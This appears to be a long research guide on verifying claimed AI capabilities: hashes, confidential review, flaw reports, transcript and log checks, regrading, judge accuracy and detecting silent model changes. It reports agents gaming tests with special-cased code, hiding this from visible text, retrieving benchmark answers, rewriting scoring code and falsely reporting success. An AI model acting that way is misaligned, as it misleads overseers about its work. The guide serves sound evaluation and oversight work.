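Carlini and colleagues published hashes of flaw reports and working attacks. They promised to replace each hash with the document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They acknowledged that until then, a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Once the document is published, a matching hash shows that they had it when they published the hash, but not whether a model wrote it, how many runs it took or whether a person helped.

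A reporter could also commit to many guesses and later reveal only those that turned out right. A public list of every commitment lets readers see how many were never revealed. Anthropic keeps such a list for software flaws, with 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If the company withdraws an entry, its hash and date stay on the list. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first listed the hash. A copy of the page saved by an independent archive is better evidence of the timing.

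For a capability claim, it is most useful to hash the complete record of the experiment: all transcripts, prompts and code, and a list of every run. If the reporter hashes each file separately before anyone asks questions, a verifier can later check that a particular transcript has not changed, even if the others remain private.

The reporter may let the verifier read the materials under supervision on the reporter's own computer, without taking copies. The verifier can then look for hints, human help and grading errors, and check that the prompts match the published description. But the verifier sees only the files the reporter chooses to show. Hashes taken earlier can show that those files are unchanged, but not that the set was complete or the original record genuine. The verifier also cannot run anything, so the visit provides no evidence that the result would recur.

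A reporter who keeps the scaffold and model private can still run them on tasks that the verifier picks. This is the best substitute for access when the question is whether the system can do a kind of task at all. New tasks rule out memorized answers, and letting the verifier pick them prevents the reporter from choosing examples that happened to work. The verifier can also include a task with no solution as a control.

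A verifier who can only submit tasks through an interface cannot see how the reporter produces the answers. The reporter could secretly use another model, let an expert step in or repeat failed runs. If each run has an independent 20% chance of success, trying every task ten times would solve about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tight deadline limits human help and repeated tries, but someone with enough computers can make the ten attempts at the same time. Watching live and receiving the server's usage records afterwards would make such deception harder. Success on the verifier's tasks is also weak evidence for the original result if those tasks are easier.

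**Transfer to a trusted body.** A government AI security institute, an independent testing group or a security firm can receive everything and run the demonstration itself. This is the only one of the four substitutes that allows a re-run. The public must then trust the body's competence and independence, and the body needs to specify in its published statement what it tested, because reading the transcripts alone does not confirm that the result recurs.

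Anthropic's ledger comes with a check by six outside security firms, which the company engaged to reproduce flaws that its models had found. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). This is good evidence that most of the reviewed flaws were real, although Anthropic chose the firms and notes that they can make mistakes. The check does not test how the models found the flaws. For that, the firms would also need the model, the scaffold and the record of failed runs.

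Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how a conference could organize confidential review. A panel of five to seven unaffiliated academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine the materials and publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. A log would record who opened the materials. Vishwarupe and colleagues recognize that few people are qualified and many of them have ties to the companies under review, so anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years would have to step aside. The trial would cover at most five papers per conference cycle, and a verifier who needs an answer within weeks could not count on having a paper included.

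### Reports sent to developers

A reporter who has found something dangerous may already have reported it to the developer. A copy of that report can save the verifier time, but its usefulness depends on the form the reporter had to fill in. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organizations and public incident databases. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a US research organization, had 53.

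Developers said that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and, because laws differ by place, where the user is. The same Claude model, for example, is available through a website, an endpoint and other companies' products, each of which can add its own instructions and safeguards. Most of the 12 reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box, so a verifier will often have to ask the reporter which version and product they used.

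Longpre and colleagues built their own form for reporting flaws after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. The resulting system, FLARE-AI, requires six fields and shows others depending on the answers, for a total of 17 to 30. It produces a standard machine-readable file. The reporter can download the file or send it to several developers and coordinating bodies at once, which helps when a flaw affects more than one company's models.

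*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar way to share reports. Coordination centers would tag each report, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta, for example, would receive reports about its Llama models. The paper also calls for standard templates, rules for testers, and safe harbor, which protects people who test systems in good faith. Safe harbor could also help verifiers, because reporters who fear losing an account or being sued have a reason to withhold transcripts.

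One convincing example in a report may be enough for a developer to start work on a fix, but a verifier also needs to know how often the behavior occurred. The report would be useful to both if it included the number of attempts and successes, the complete transcripts and the returned model identifiers. The verifier should also ask when the reporter sent it, because if the developer has since added a safeguard, a later refusal does not show that the original demonstration failed.

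### How much help to accept from the reporter

Angermeir and colleagues did not contact the researchers whose studies they re-ran, because help from them could introduce bias and would conflict with the aim of an independent attempt. This made their findings a fair measure of what a stranger could do with the published materials. However, six of the 18 studies lacked files, some of which the original researchers might have supplied if asked by email. A verifier who wants to know whether a dangerous capability is real usually needs to fill such gaps.

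A missing script from the original experiment brings the verifier's set-up closer to the reporter's, but advice given after a failed attempt may move it further away. The reporter knows which changes tend to make the demonstration work, and may suggest a clearer prompt or a better starting point without noticing that the original model never had it. Weidener and colleagues got large shifts from new system prompts, so even a rewording that seems harmless could matter a lot. The reporter also has a stake in the outcome, and may send the cleanest files or explain away every failure.

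A verifier can keep the reproduction mostly independent of the reporter by making the first attempt with the materials as received and recording the result before asking for help. Later questions to the reporter should be in writing and about the original runs, such as "Which version of this package did you use?", not about how to make the next run succeed. If the team is large enough, one person can handle this correspondence and pass on only the files and facts, so that the people running the tests do not see the reporter's suggestions. If the verifier does try a suggestion, the report should list those runs separately and state the suggestion beside the result.

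## Checking the transcripts and outputs before running anything

A verifier can settle part of a claim at little cost by reading the reporter's records before running the model. If the output fails a sound test, or the transcript shows the agent copying a published answer, the reporter's evidence does not support the claim, whatever a new run might show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that reading a small set of logs closely is more informative than doing extra runs. However, reading the records cannot show that a result would recur.

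### Completeness and consistency

The verifier first counts the runs in the files and compares the total with the reporter's figure and, if possible, with the provider's usage records. Gaps in the run numbering may mean that the reporter left out failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Britain's AI Security Institute and several other groups, describes removing empty and incomplete runs before the analysis begins. A verifier should find out why those runs stopped before removing them, because an abandoned run may be a failure.

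Each run's log should also be complete. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the agent's instructions can be hard to reconstruct, because the task, the scaffold and the provider may each add some. Without all of these instructions, a verifier cannot tell whether an action broke the rules.

Token counts and timestamps help the verifier check the rest of the transcript. Many scaffolds resend the whole conversation at every step, so the number of input tokens should keep rising. A sudden drop usually means the scaffold trimmed the conversation, and a jump with no matching message suggests the transcript is missing something. A model that writes 80 tokens per second needs 50 minutes to produce 240,000 tokens, so if the timestamps cover only ten minutes, either several agents worked at once or the record is wrong. A long pause before a breakthrough could be an outage or a person working on the problem,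 so the verifier should ask which it was. The verifier should also check that the model name recorded for every response, not just the first, matches the report.

### Replaying the tool calls

A replay repeats the agent's recorded actions without the model. The verifier starts a clean copy of the environment, runs the recorded commands in order, and compares each result with the one in the transcript.

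Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, rebuilt runs of agents that fix software bugs. After each command, they compared the printed output, the list of changed files and the exit code with those of the original run. They used 26 rules, fixed in advance, to ignore irrelevant differences such as timestamps, temporary file names and memory addresses. They rejected a run at the first real mismatch. They rebuilt 70 of 94 runs (74%), and the other 24 had printed values that change from one execution to the next.

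A mismatch between the replay and the transcript is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the transcript is false. It may come from a missing package, a website that has changed or an edited tool result. Shen and colleagues had the exact starting environment, so a verifier without it should expect more mismatches than they did. Actions on live services are usually impossible to replay, and if the run involved an attack, the replay should run on an isolated copy with no outside network access. A match shows that the commands have the effects recorded in the transcript, but a person rather than the model could have typed them.

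### Grading the output again

The verifier can next run the reporter's grader on the saved output, and then a separate test that the agent never saw. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) shows why the separate test matters. Ghosh gave Claude models programming tasks whose visible tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the visible tests on 39 of 180, every time by adding a special case to its code to fit the faulty test. Ghosh then ran the original, correct tests on a copy of the files taken after the agent had stopped, and these caught all 39.

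A flaw of this kind undid a well-known claim in February 2025. The Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana reported that these kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Outsiders then tested the released code. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the error to a subtle mistake in the code. Sakana apologized and acknowledged that its system had exploited the evaluation, in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It also tightened the tests and promised a revised paper.

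The leak mentioned earlier, in which correct results stay in a graphics chip's memory, can let a kernel pass without doing any work. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that the grader may read those leftovers as the kernel's own output, and an empty program runs very fast. A very large claimed speed-up can also be a warning, since no kernel can finish sooner than the chip can read its input. Clark found some of Sakana's other results impressive, so the flaw did not discredit every kernel. But the outsiders did not need the model or its transcripts to show that the headline figure was wrong.

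Someone should read the output even when it is correct. GSO is a benchmark in which agents speed up real software. Its maintainers report in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark in ways that the correctness tests missed.

Regrading can also show that the original score understated agents' ability. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks in the airline part of τ-bench that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as wrong database entries and reference answers that broke the airline's own policy. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

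### Hints, looked-up answers and tampering

The verifier should mark how much help each human message in the transcript gave the model, and of what kind. "Continue" gives almost none, but "It isn't in the login code" rules out a false lead, and a file name may supply the key step. Hints can also come from the system prompt, notes left in a folder or summaries of earlier sessions, so the verifier should mark those too.

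*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a public comparison of AI agents that ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. The team used a language model to search some of the transcripts. On τ-bench, the scaffold gave each agent worked examples from a file in the benchmark's official code, and the search revealed that this file contained tasks from the test itself. The team discarded the results of those runs, on which it had already spent about $1,000.

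The same inspection found eight cases in which agents researching questions on the web came across the benchmark's answers, on Hugging Face or on a preprint server. Some did not use what they found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that the answer to one question was "McDonald's" and then searched for confirmation, while GPT-4.1 saw an answer in a summary of a paper and continued without using it. A verifier therefore has to establish whether the agent could reach the answer, whether it did, and whether the answer affected the result.

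Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguished the opportunity for a leak from proof of one when they audited the leaderboard's nine benchmarks. For 35 of 40 web searches about one benchmark's tasks, the top ten results included a page linked to the task, and seven searches led directly to the solution. They treated these hits only as leads. They confirmed leaks through the scaffold or test code in four of the nine set-ups, but confirmed no case of an agent retrieving answers during a run. Kapoor and colleagues had published examples of such retrieval, so the two teams evidently required different evidence.

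What the agent asked for is much stronger evidence that it looked up the answer than a visit to a site that hosts datasets. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a search agent that opened a benchmark file on Hugging Face with the stated goal of finding the question and its reference answer, which the file supplied. Another agent opened old evaluation logs and found an earlier agent's answer.

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) lists signs of tampering: code that maps problem numbers to answers, attempts to read hidden folders, and repeated submissions of the same problem to the grader. Kirgis and colleagues also describe agents that rewrote the scoring code and others that found the finished fix in a project's version history. Such behavior is common when agents have the opportunity. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, agents took them in 57% of runs.

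Reading only the end of a transcript, where a frustrated agent might start to cheat, can miss earlier cheating. Half of the 55 cheats Ghosh studied came by the model's fourth turn, and 16 came before the agent had run any test. The number of failed tests beforehand did not distinguish cheats from other runs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps. A shortcut that appears only in failed runs cannot have inflated the success rate.

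### How often automated readers are wrong

The transcript of a long run can fill thousands of pages, so verifiers need software to search it. Keyword searches miss passages that are worded differently. Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts of hacking exercises for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in many other ways. A language model can judge what a passage means, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question it is asked.

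*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well model judges detect "false success", where an agent wrongly reports that it has finished. It used AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Work | What the judge had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Broken instructions, or efforts to check results | People agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags they reviewed |
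| Ghosh | Code written to fit a faulty test | The judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | False success in customer service | No judge scored above 0.65 |
| Shen and colleagues | The step at which a failed run went wrong | 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step |

Ghosh's cheats were easy to recognize because the special case was visible in the code. The evidence of a false success is often the absence of something, such as a database change the agent never made. In one test, researchers told GPT-4o that an agent that only reads data cannot complete a task that requires changing it, but GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.394 to 0.537. A few lines of ordinary code could check whether the data had changed, so a verifier should use a model only for checks that simpler software cannot do.

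A judge's flags also need checking. Something odd had happened in each of the five honest runs that Ghosh's judge flagged. In three, the agent had adapted its code to fit a test that was accidentally faulty, and in the other two it had tried to install a package without network access. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two newest judges each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

Kapoor and colleagues checked only the flagged transcripts, so their figures don't show how many cases the judge missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If a verifier reads 60 of these and finds nothing, the judge could still be missing cases in up to about 5% of the unflagged runs. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the judge cite the passage behind each verdict, because judges sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

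### Checking an output is not checking who produced it

A verifier can sometimes confirm an output completely and still know little about how a model got there. One example involves the elliptic curves used in much of modern cryptography. In the late 1990s, designers generated a widely used US set of these curves from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explaining their origin. In 2023, Valsorda offered a reward for the origin of five of the seeds in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found their origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reported that month in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that he had reproduced the result.

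His check did not require Claude. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong method would match a given seed by chance about once in 2¹⁶⁰ tries. Even a search through billions of possible starting times would almost never produce a match by chance. The match therefore confirms the origin of the seeds, but it does not show how Anthropic's staff described the problem, whether anyone suggested the clock, or how many earlier attempts had failed.

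The same applies to a machine-checked proof, in which software confirms that every step follows from the stated assumptions. The verifier still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the reporter's claim and adds no assumption that makes it easier to prove. After that, nobody needs to repeat the search, which may have taken far longer than the check. The theorem holds whether a model found the proof alone or a mathematician supplied the main idea.

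Deciding who produced an output takes other evidence: all the prompts and human messages, the names of the models served, the provider's usage records and, ideally, a new run. It helps if the answer was previously unknown, as with the seeds, because the model could not have looked it up, although a human could still have helped.

### What a transcript leaves out

Providers often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Anthropic's service omitted the reasoning by default in Ghosh's study, so his records do not contain it. In their 52 cheating runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never mentioned the special case in their visible text while they worked. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed it in every cheating run, including three by a smaller model. A transcript with no sign of cheating is therefore weak evidence of honest work, and a reporter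 who still has access to the original session can learn a lot by asking for a final report.

Anyone who controls the computer that stores a log can edit it, and sometimes this includes the agent. Ghosh showed this with a script that rewrote an agent's transcript and hid two commands from a simple keyword-based judge. Both commands still appeared in a second record, which a program outside the agent's reach had signed as each command ran. In 40 trial runs, Sonnet never touched its transcript. Signing protects against the agent but not necessarily against the reporter, who may hold the signing keys, and Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have to take his word on this. Records held by the provider are harder for the reporter to alter.

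A transcript also shows only one path through a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure how much repeated runs differ by counting the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into another, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Two 20-step runs that are five edits apart have a distance of 0.25. If a reporter supplies several transcripts with large distances between them, the published success may have followed a route that the model rarely takes. With only one transcript, the verifier cannot calculate the distance, and the reporter may have picked the best of many runs.

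### Resuming a run from the middle

A verifier who can afford some model calls can find out where luck or a hint decided the outcome. The method is to restore the agent and its environment at some point in the original run, let it continue many times, and count how often it succeeds. Shen and colleagues define the value of a point as

V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, remaining budget),

where h_t is everything that the agent has done and seen up to step t. At the start, V is the agent's normal success rate on the task, p. At the end of a successful run it is 1, so the changes along the way add up to 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.1 and V jumps from 0.15 to 0.80 at step 12, when the agent happens to open the right file. That one step accounts for 0.65 of the total rise of 0.90, or about 72%.

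Shen and colleagues applied the method to failed runs, looking for falls in V. They replayed the recorded commands to rebuild the environment at regular intervals and ran eight continuations from each point. Where V changed sharply between two points, they tested the midpoint and repeated this until they had narrowed the change to one step. They then increased the number of continuations on each side of that step to 32. In one run, the agent searched for the wrong part of a program at step 6. The search looked harmless in the transcript, but successful continuations fell from 9 in 32 before it to none in 32 after it. Across the runs, the decisive step typically came about 28% of the way through, often before the agent had edited anything.

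This explains why the judges in the study did so badly. They tended to pick the point where a mistake became visible, but at 107 of the 162 steps they named, the agent's chance of success had not fallen. A single decisive step may not exist, though. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and in simulated repeats the method itself found the exact step only 28% of the time. A verifier should usually report a range of steps rather than a single one.

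The full procedure took an average of 331 continuations per run, and Kapoor and colleagues ruled out a similar method because of the cost. Testing one hint takes only 64 continuations, 32 from just before the human message and 32 from just after it. A large difference in success rate shows that the hint mattered. If the model had asked a question, the runs without the hint need a neutral reply, such as "Use your own judgment". *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns against deleting a step, because that can leave the agent in a situation it would never normally meet. It also points out that a step may matter only because it changes a later choice, so each continuation should run to the end.

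Hidden reasoning makes all of this harder with commercial models. Shen and colleagues used models they could run themselves, with reasoning turned off, so the transcript held everything the agent had worked out. A commercial model may have planned in reasoning that the verifier never receives. Claude Fable 5.2 also loses its stored reasoning when replayed from an unlinked account. The agent then continues without its plan, so a low success rate may reflect the missing reasoning rather than an unlucky position.

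The verifier can check that the agent has been restored properly by resuming a successful run just before its end, where nearly every continuation should succeed. If many fail, the agent has not been restored properly, and the verifier cannot trust the values at earlier points. Alternatively, the reporter can run the continuations from the original account, while the verifier chooses the starting points and the number of runs and receives every transcript.

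## Getting the same model and noticing when it has changed

A verifier has to run the same model the reporter used, and a matching name does not guarantee that. Providers retire models, point old names at new versions, and change the software and safeguards around a model without renaming it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that these changes can happen even while a study is collecting its data. The verifier has to establish which model the reported name referred to, then check that the service stays the same until the last run.

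### What a model name covers

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The shorter name "gpt-4o" is an alias, which can switch to another version without warning, as Yang found. Verifiers should therefore request the snapshot and save the model identifier that comes back with every response.

A snapshot is supposed to fix the model's parameters, but the provider controls other things that affect the output. One is routing, which determines which machine, and sometimes which company, answers a request. OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, offers more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and several providers may serve the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Anyone using a gateway should specify the provider as well as the model.

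Providers can also compress a model through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed for the parameters, but the rounding changes some outputs. A provider might do this to save money without changing the model's name.

A model's behavior can also change without its provider intending it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or a bad update. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A demonstration from those weeks may have understated what the model could do, even though its transcripts would show the right model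 name.

### Blocked runs and inability

Safeguards are another layer around the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable's safety classifiers (separate programs that check for signs of misuse) can stop a run that Mythos would allow.

Suppose a security firm reports that Mythos found the flaw in an isolated test server in 30% of its runs. A university group then makes 20 attempts with Fable. The classifiers stop 14 of them, and the other six fail. Only those six runs tested the ability to the end, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail six in a row about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). If the group reports "0 out of 20", the evidence against the claim will look much stronger than it is, because the same model would fail 20 times in a row only about 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰).

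Even the six completed runs may be a biased sample. A run that is getting close to a working attack is more likely to trigger a classifier, so the classifiers may stop the most promising runs and let the least promising ones finish. The group can safely report only that the success rate in its 20 runs would have been between 0% and 70% without the blocks.

It helps to record "blocked" as a third outcome beside success and failure, and to note the step where the block occurred. If the model named the right flaw before the classifier stopped it, the run counts as a success for the claim that the model can find the flaw. The log should also separate classifier blocks from refusals the model wrote itself, because those refusals might also occur with Mythos.

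A verifier in this position can apply for access to Mythos, or ask an organization that has it to run the written plan and share every transcript. The verifier can also test a harmless task that needs much the same skill, such as finding the cause of an ordinary crash. Rewording the prompt until it passes the classifier is a poor substitute, since it changes the demonstration and may break the provider's rules. A verifier who succeeds on Fable doesn't need these alternatives. The underlying model is the same, so if it can do the task under stricter safeguards, it can presumably do it under looser ones.

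### How soon models disappear

A re-run on the same model has to happen before the provider retires it. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how soon after publication models are retired in one field. They used a language model to extract model names from the abstracts of biomedical papers, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting each model once per paper. In about 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, or about 18 months.

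Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available from June 2024 to October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that mentioned it came out after it was withdrawn. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected these dates in July 2026, OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4, the most frequently mentioned model, on October 23, 2026, and the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. Providers can change these dates, so a verifier should check the provider's deprecation page (its public list of retirement dates) before planning any runs. If the date is close, the verifier should do the runs that count before the less urgent controls.

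The 42% is only a rough estimate of how much work will be impossible to repeat. Wolfrath and colleagues read abstracts rather than full papers, so some studies may have used a snapshot with a different retirement date. But they also left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to repeat, and did not count models that changed while keeping their names.

Open-weight models made up about 12% of the mentions. They have no retirement date, because anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running them, but hosting services do stop offering them. When Sarkar checked the 15 models named in his study on August 17, 2026, he could no longer query ten of them. One was an open-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, which the hosting service had retired a month earlier. A verifier could still download and run Gemma 3, but usually only the developer can run a closed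 model after it is retired.

### The two versions of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains AI benchmarks, to test an early version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each. At the prices ARC Prize later used to estimate costs, the first test cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560.

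OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize tested it on the same kind of puzzle, and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, but someone who knew only the name might have concluded that the December result was false. The released model could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and was not available with the large computing budget used in December. OpenAI had also trained the early version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released version directly on the benchmark.

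Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published figures do not show which did or by how much. The April test therefore showed what customers could get from o3 at low and medium effort, but it neither confirmed nor refuted the December result. ARC Prize handled the evidence well. It added a notice to its December post that the released model was not the one it had tested. It had already published the prompt, the attempts and the results from the expensive runs, so outsiders can still examine those runs even though they cannot repeat them.

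The highest effort setting should have come closest to the December test, but most of its requests failed or timed out. It returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those, or about 30, were correct. The score is about 30% if the 63 missing answers count as failures, and about 93% if they count as successes. The true score was probably well below 93%, because the early answers were more accurate than the late ones, and weaker settings also tended to fail on the puzzles with missing answers. ARC Prize kept these results off its leaderboard. A verifier whose runs time out has the same problem as one whose runs trigger a classifier, and should report the range.

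### Detecting a silent change with log probabilities

OpenAI announced that o3 had changed. When a provider doesn't announce a change, a verifier has to look for signs of one in the endpoint's output. The cheapest published method is log probability tracking, from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

The prompt is a single letter, "x", and the request limits the reply to one token. The endpoint returns that token with a list of the most likely candidates and their log probabilities. Most changes to a model affect all or much of it, so they tend to shift these numbers even for such a trivial prompt.

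The difficulty is that the numbers also vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each one together with other users' requests. The test therefore compares averages:

1. Send the prompt N times on the first date and N times on the second.
2. List every token that appears in any of the 2N responses. If a response leaves out one of these tokens, give the token the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.
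3. For each token i, compute its average log probability on the first date, aᵢ, and on the second, bᵢ.
4. Compute S = (1/K) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where K is the number of tokens on the list.
5. Shuffle the 2N responses into two random groups of N, compute S for the shuffled groups, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as it was for the real dates.

If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and randomly shuffling them should often separate the responses as well as the real dates do. A very small p-value means that shuffled dates rarely separate them that well.

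Here is an invented example with four responses per date and two tokens, A and B.

| Response | A, first date | B, first date | A, second date | B, second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 | −0.58 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 | −0.62 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, so S = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. A's probability fell from about 61% to 55%, and B's rose from about 30% to 37%. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four, few enough to check them all instead of shuffling at random. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S of 0.15, because mixing the dates brings the averages closer together. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

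With three responses per date, there would be only 20 ways to divide them between the dates, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10, so no change, however large, could pass the cut-off. The responses should also span several hours on each date, because if each set comes from a single minute, an ordinary difference between two of the provider's machines can look like a change of model.

To measure the test's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them further, deleting parameters or adding random noise. They then tried to distinguish each altered version from its original, using ten responses per prompt from each model. They compared log probability tracking with two other methods, one that scores answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one that compares longer passages of text. The table gives accuracy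 as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Longer passages | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the algebra questions may be about as accurate overall, but they cost more than 2,000 times as much. Log probabilities were better at catching small changes. They reliably revealed the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's parameters, whereas the algebra test was reliable only when about 6% were deleted, and the longer passages only when half were. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that alters a model far less than ordinary training does.

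The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With 8,760 hourly tests a year, a cut-off of 0.05 would have produced about 440 false alarms per endpoint, so they instead compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the 0.15 in the example would not have counted.

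Even by this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their parameters are published. The team could not confirm what had happened. xAI and Fireworks did not answer its questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

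The main obstacle to using this test is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and GPT-6 Astra does not. Providers can also unintentionally interfere with the test. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there.

### Tests that need only the text

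An endpoint that hides its log probabilities still returns text, and for some prompts that text is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. In their second paper, Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs and use them to build a test called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

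The formula for temperature explains the sensitivity. If two tokens dominate and their scores differ by d, the probability of the higher one at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)).

When two tokens are perfectly tied, the gap d between them is 0 and the probability p of getting the first is 0.5 at any temperature. If a slight change to the model moves d to 0.01, p rises only to 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, and detecting that would take tens of thousands of responses. At a temperature of 0.001, p rises to 0.99995, so the endpoint goes from choosing between the two tokens at random to giving the same one almost every time. If the gap had been 1 to begin with, the endpoint would have given the same token before and after the change. Low temperature therefore makes border inputs very sensitive to small changes in the model, but it makes nearly all other prompts useless for detecting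 them.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round their numbers, which creates some ties, and small variations between identical requests can tip near-ties either way. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The team tried this on 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them.

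The standard form of B3IT uses five border inputs, with 50 responses to each as the baseline and three new responses to each at every later check. If the responses to each input were evenly split between two tokens and the model hasn't changed, the three new responses to any one input will all match a quarter of the time, so a match on one input is weak evidence of a change. This will happen for all five inputs in only about one in a thousand checks (0.25⁵), so a check where it does is good evidence of a change.

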